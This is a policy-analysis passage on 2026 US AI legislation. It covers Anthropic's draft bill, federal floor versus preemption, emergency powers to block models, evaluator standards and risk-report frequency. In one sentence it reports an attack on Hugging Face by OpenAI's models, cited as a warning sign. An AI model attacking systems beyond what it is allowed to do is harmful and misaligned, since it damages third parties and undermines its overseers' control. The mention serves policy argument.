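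The revision Cimino promised would return some authority to the states. He saw an important role for them in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut down its own models. Letting states set evaluator standards departs from the June framework, which had named evaluator licensing as something Congress might take over. Cimino still wanted common federal standards for incident reports and publishing test results.

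Cimino wanted courts to act quickly on blocking a model in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, with safeguards against abuse of the power. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. Mowshowitz objected that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. The June framework's temporary emergency orders would have allowed something like this.

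Cimino was also willing to reconsider the harm thresholds. Mowshowitz thought they had always been a compromise between people worried about AI and an industry that wanted them higher. He argued that the balance of power had since changed, and cited the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as an example. Such an attack can be a serious warning even if it causes far less than $1 billion in damage.

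Cimino gave a political reason for keeping some preemption. He wrote that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. This is probably true, but it only explains why Anthropic might accept preemption in exchange for a good bill, not why the company offered preemption in a weak bill before anyone had bargained with it.

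### Amodei's case for a floor

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei set out five principles that were much tougher than the draft in his essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He based them on the view that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

In *AI*, a commentary on the essay, Parekh (2026) explains what the principles would involve. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks from the time they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations licensed by the government, would test models. The government could stop a training run or a release if a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as examiners work inside large banks. Amodei also wanted a waiting period before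 a company could use a new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic was already trying a 14-day version.

Parekh reports that Amodei wanted any federal bill to be primarily a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He intended his principles for state and foreign laws too. As in June, obeying the rules would not protect a company from lawsuits.

About a week later, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a post on X, replying to a campaigner for AI regulation who had accused the company of inconsistency. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published the full post in translation as *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei promised that Anthropic would support the five principles, with federal law mainly as a floor.

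Amodei also admitted that Anthropic should not have made the October draft look like a complete bill and that the draft's preemption clause was too broad, and he took responsibility for both mistakes. He had not read the draft himself. He explained that it was a quick attempt to answer requests from congressional offices, and that he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington if Anthropic had been seriously pushing to pass a bill. By contrast, he wrote, he had spent hours a day for several weeks in 2024 studying the text of SB 1047 and talking to other companies.

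Amodei maintained that Anthropic had always lobbied for what its public documents proposed. That is hard to reconcile with his admission about the preemption clause, since the June framework had asked for a narrow one. Carelessness is a believable explanation, given how quickly the company disowned the wording. But congressional staff use drafts like this as a starting point, and a law that copied the clause would have overridden the state laws whether or not Amodei had read it.

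Amodei's record on state laws is better evidence of what he wants. He wrote that Anthropic had worked hard to fight several attempts at federal preemption in 2025 and 2026. He said SB 53 had made it possible to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic had played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he called the strongest in the country. This is his own account, but it makes the October draft seem even odder, because the draft would have overridden the Illinois law only three months after the governor signed it.

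Amodei still defended a role for the courts. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody forces it to follow a careful procedure, and that having to justify decisions to a judge tends to make an agency more rigorous. This is plausible, and a fair reply to people who assume that a court procedure must favour the industry. It does not answer Mowshowitz's point about speed, but a temporary order followed by a quick hearing could satisfy both of them.

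It is unclear how much a federal law that is "mainly" a floor would leave to the states. In June, Anthropic thought Congress might take over risk testing, evaluator licensing and related reporting. If those are the exceptions Amodei has in mind, states could go further than federal law on almost everything except the main subjects of the frontier AI laws they have passed. Amodei was not sure whether Anthropic would write another bill. He thought an informal framework that members of Congress could draw on for their own bills might work better.

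### Monthly reports under a floor and a ceiling

Suppose Congress requires large developers to publish a risk report every January and July, the frequency Anthropic proposed in June. A state then passes a law requiring one every month.

**If the federal law is a floor**, the state can enforce its rule. Tarn has to publish twelve reports a year, and its January and July reports can satisfy both laws if they contain everything each law requires. The federal rule still protects people in other states, because a state that required only one report a year could not excuse Tarn from the second.

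If the federal law is a ceiling on reporting, the state cannot enforce its rule, and Tarn publishes two reports a year. The state's residents can ask Congress to require more reporting, or hope that Tarn publishes more voluntarily.

The difference matters most when models are improving quickly. Suppose Tarn discovers in February that its model has become much better at breaking into water plants. Readers would learn of it in March under the floor, but might wait until July under the ceiling, unless a new release or a serious incident triggered another disclosure. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, one doubling every 4.7 months, models' cyber abilities would grow about 2.4-fold between half-yearly reports, but only about 16% between monthly ones. Anthropic noted in June that more frequent reports might become necessary if AI progress sped up.

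Monthly reports also have drawbacks. Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long, and no company could carefully write twelve of those a year. Outside evaluators would struggle to review them all. Tarn would probably publish short updates instead, which might be enough for the state's purpose.

Because Tarn would post its reports online, people across the country could read what a single state required it to publish. Supporters of a floor see this as an advantage, since everyone benefits from the most demanding state's rule. Ted Cruz's committee objected to this kind of influence in 2025, arguing that one state should not set AI rules for the entire country. The objection is weaker for a reporting rule than for a product ban, because Tarn can obey both state and federal law without changing its model, and people in other states lose nothing by being able to read more reports. Even under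 a floor, federal law would prevail if a state ordered Tarn to publish something that Congress had ordered it to keep secret.

Anthropic's 2026 statements point to different results for this state. Under the June framework, Congress could have blocked the monthly rule, because risk reports are closely related to risk testing, but only after passing a very strong federal law. The October draft would probably have blocked the rule immediately because it concerns public disclosure. Under Amodei's December position, the state could go ahead with the rule unless reporting counted as one of his exceptions.

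A plan in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, and it set Anthropic against other large technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The plan would remain in force under a federal law that set yearly audits as a minimum, but not under one that barred states from requiring more frequent audits.

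### What Congress might accept

During 2026, the federal bills moved towards a floor. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their July bill focused on state laws about frontier AI. None of the three proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in December would override stronger state laws.

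| Proposal | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Overrides state AI laws for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Overrides laws on frontier AI such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but spares child safety and some other subjects |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Much the same, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft, by December | Lets states keep stronger laws |

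The earlier versions were bargains that gave Obernolte a pause in state lawmaking and Trahan federal safety rules. According to Arnold and Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before he persuaded Trahan. Trahan wrote that the news of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the draft.

Such a bargain was necessary because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Before the midterm elections, the Institute for Law & AI calculated that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass a new moratorium outside the budget process. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concluded that overriding state AI laws would take a compromise between the parties, even with White House support.

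Democrats will control both chambers from January, so a federal floor has a better chance of reaching a vote than it had in 2025. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, had already argued for a strong floor that includes bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. But Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and many Republicans want a single national rule. So does President Trump, who wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". A bill would need either his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

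In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI law can help consumers and companies only if it replaces state laws, because experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork of laws to be costly, confusing and self-defeating. For frontier models, this is a reasonable argument against fifty different definitions and reporting forms, but a weaker one against a state that asks for more of the same thing, particularly when the rules apply only to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

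That distinction could lead to a compromise in which Congress sets the definitions and report format nationwide, and states can require additional reports or stricter audits in that format. Companies would get much of the uniformity they want, and states could still respond if Congress fell behind. Some Republicans would probably still refuse, since they object to what states such as California require as well as to the paperwork. If no agreement is possible, the state laws will stay in force, and Amodei has said he will campaign for strong rules in the states as well as in Congress.
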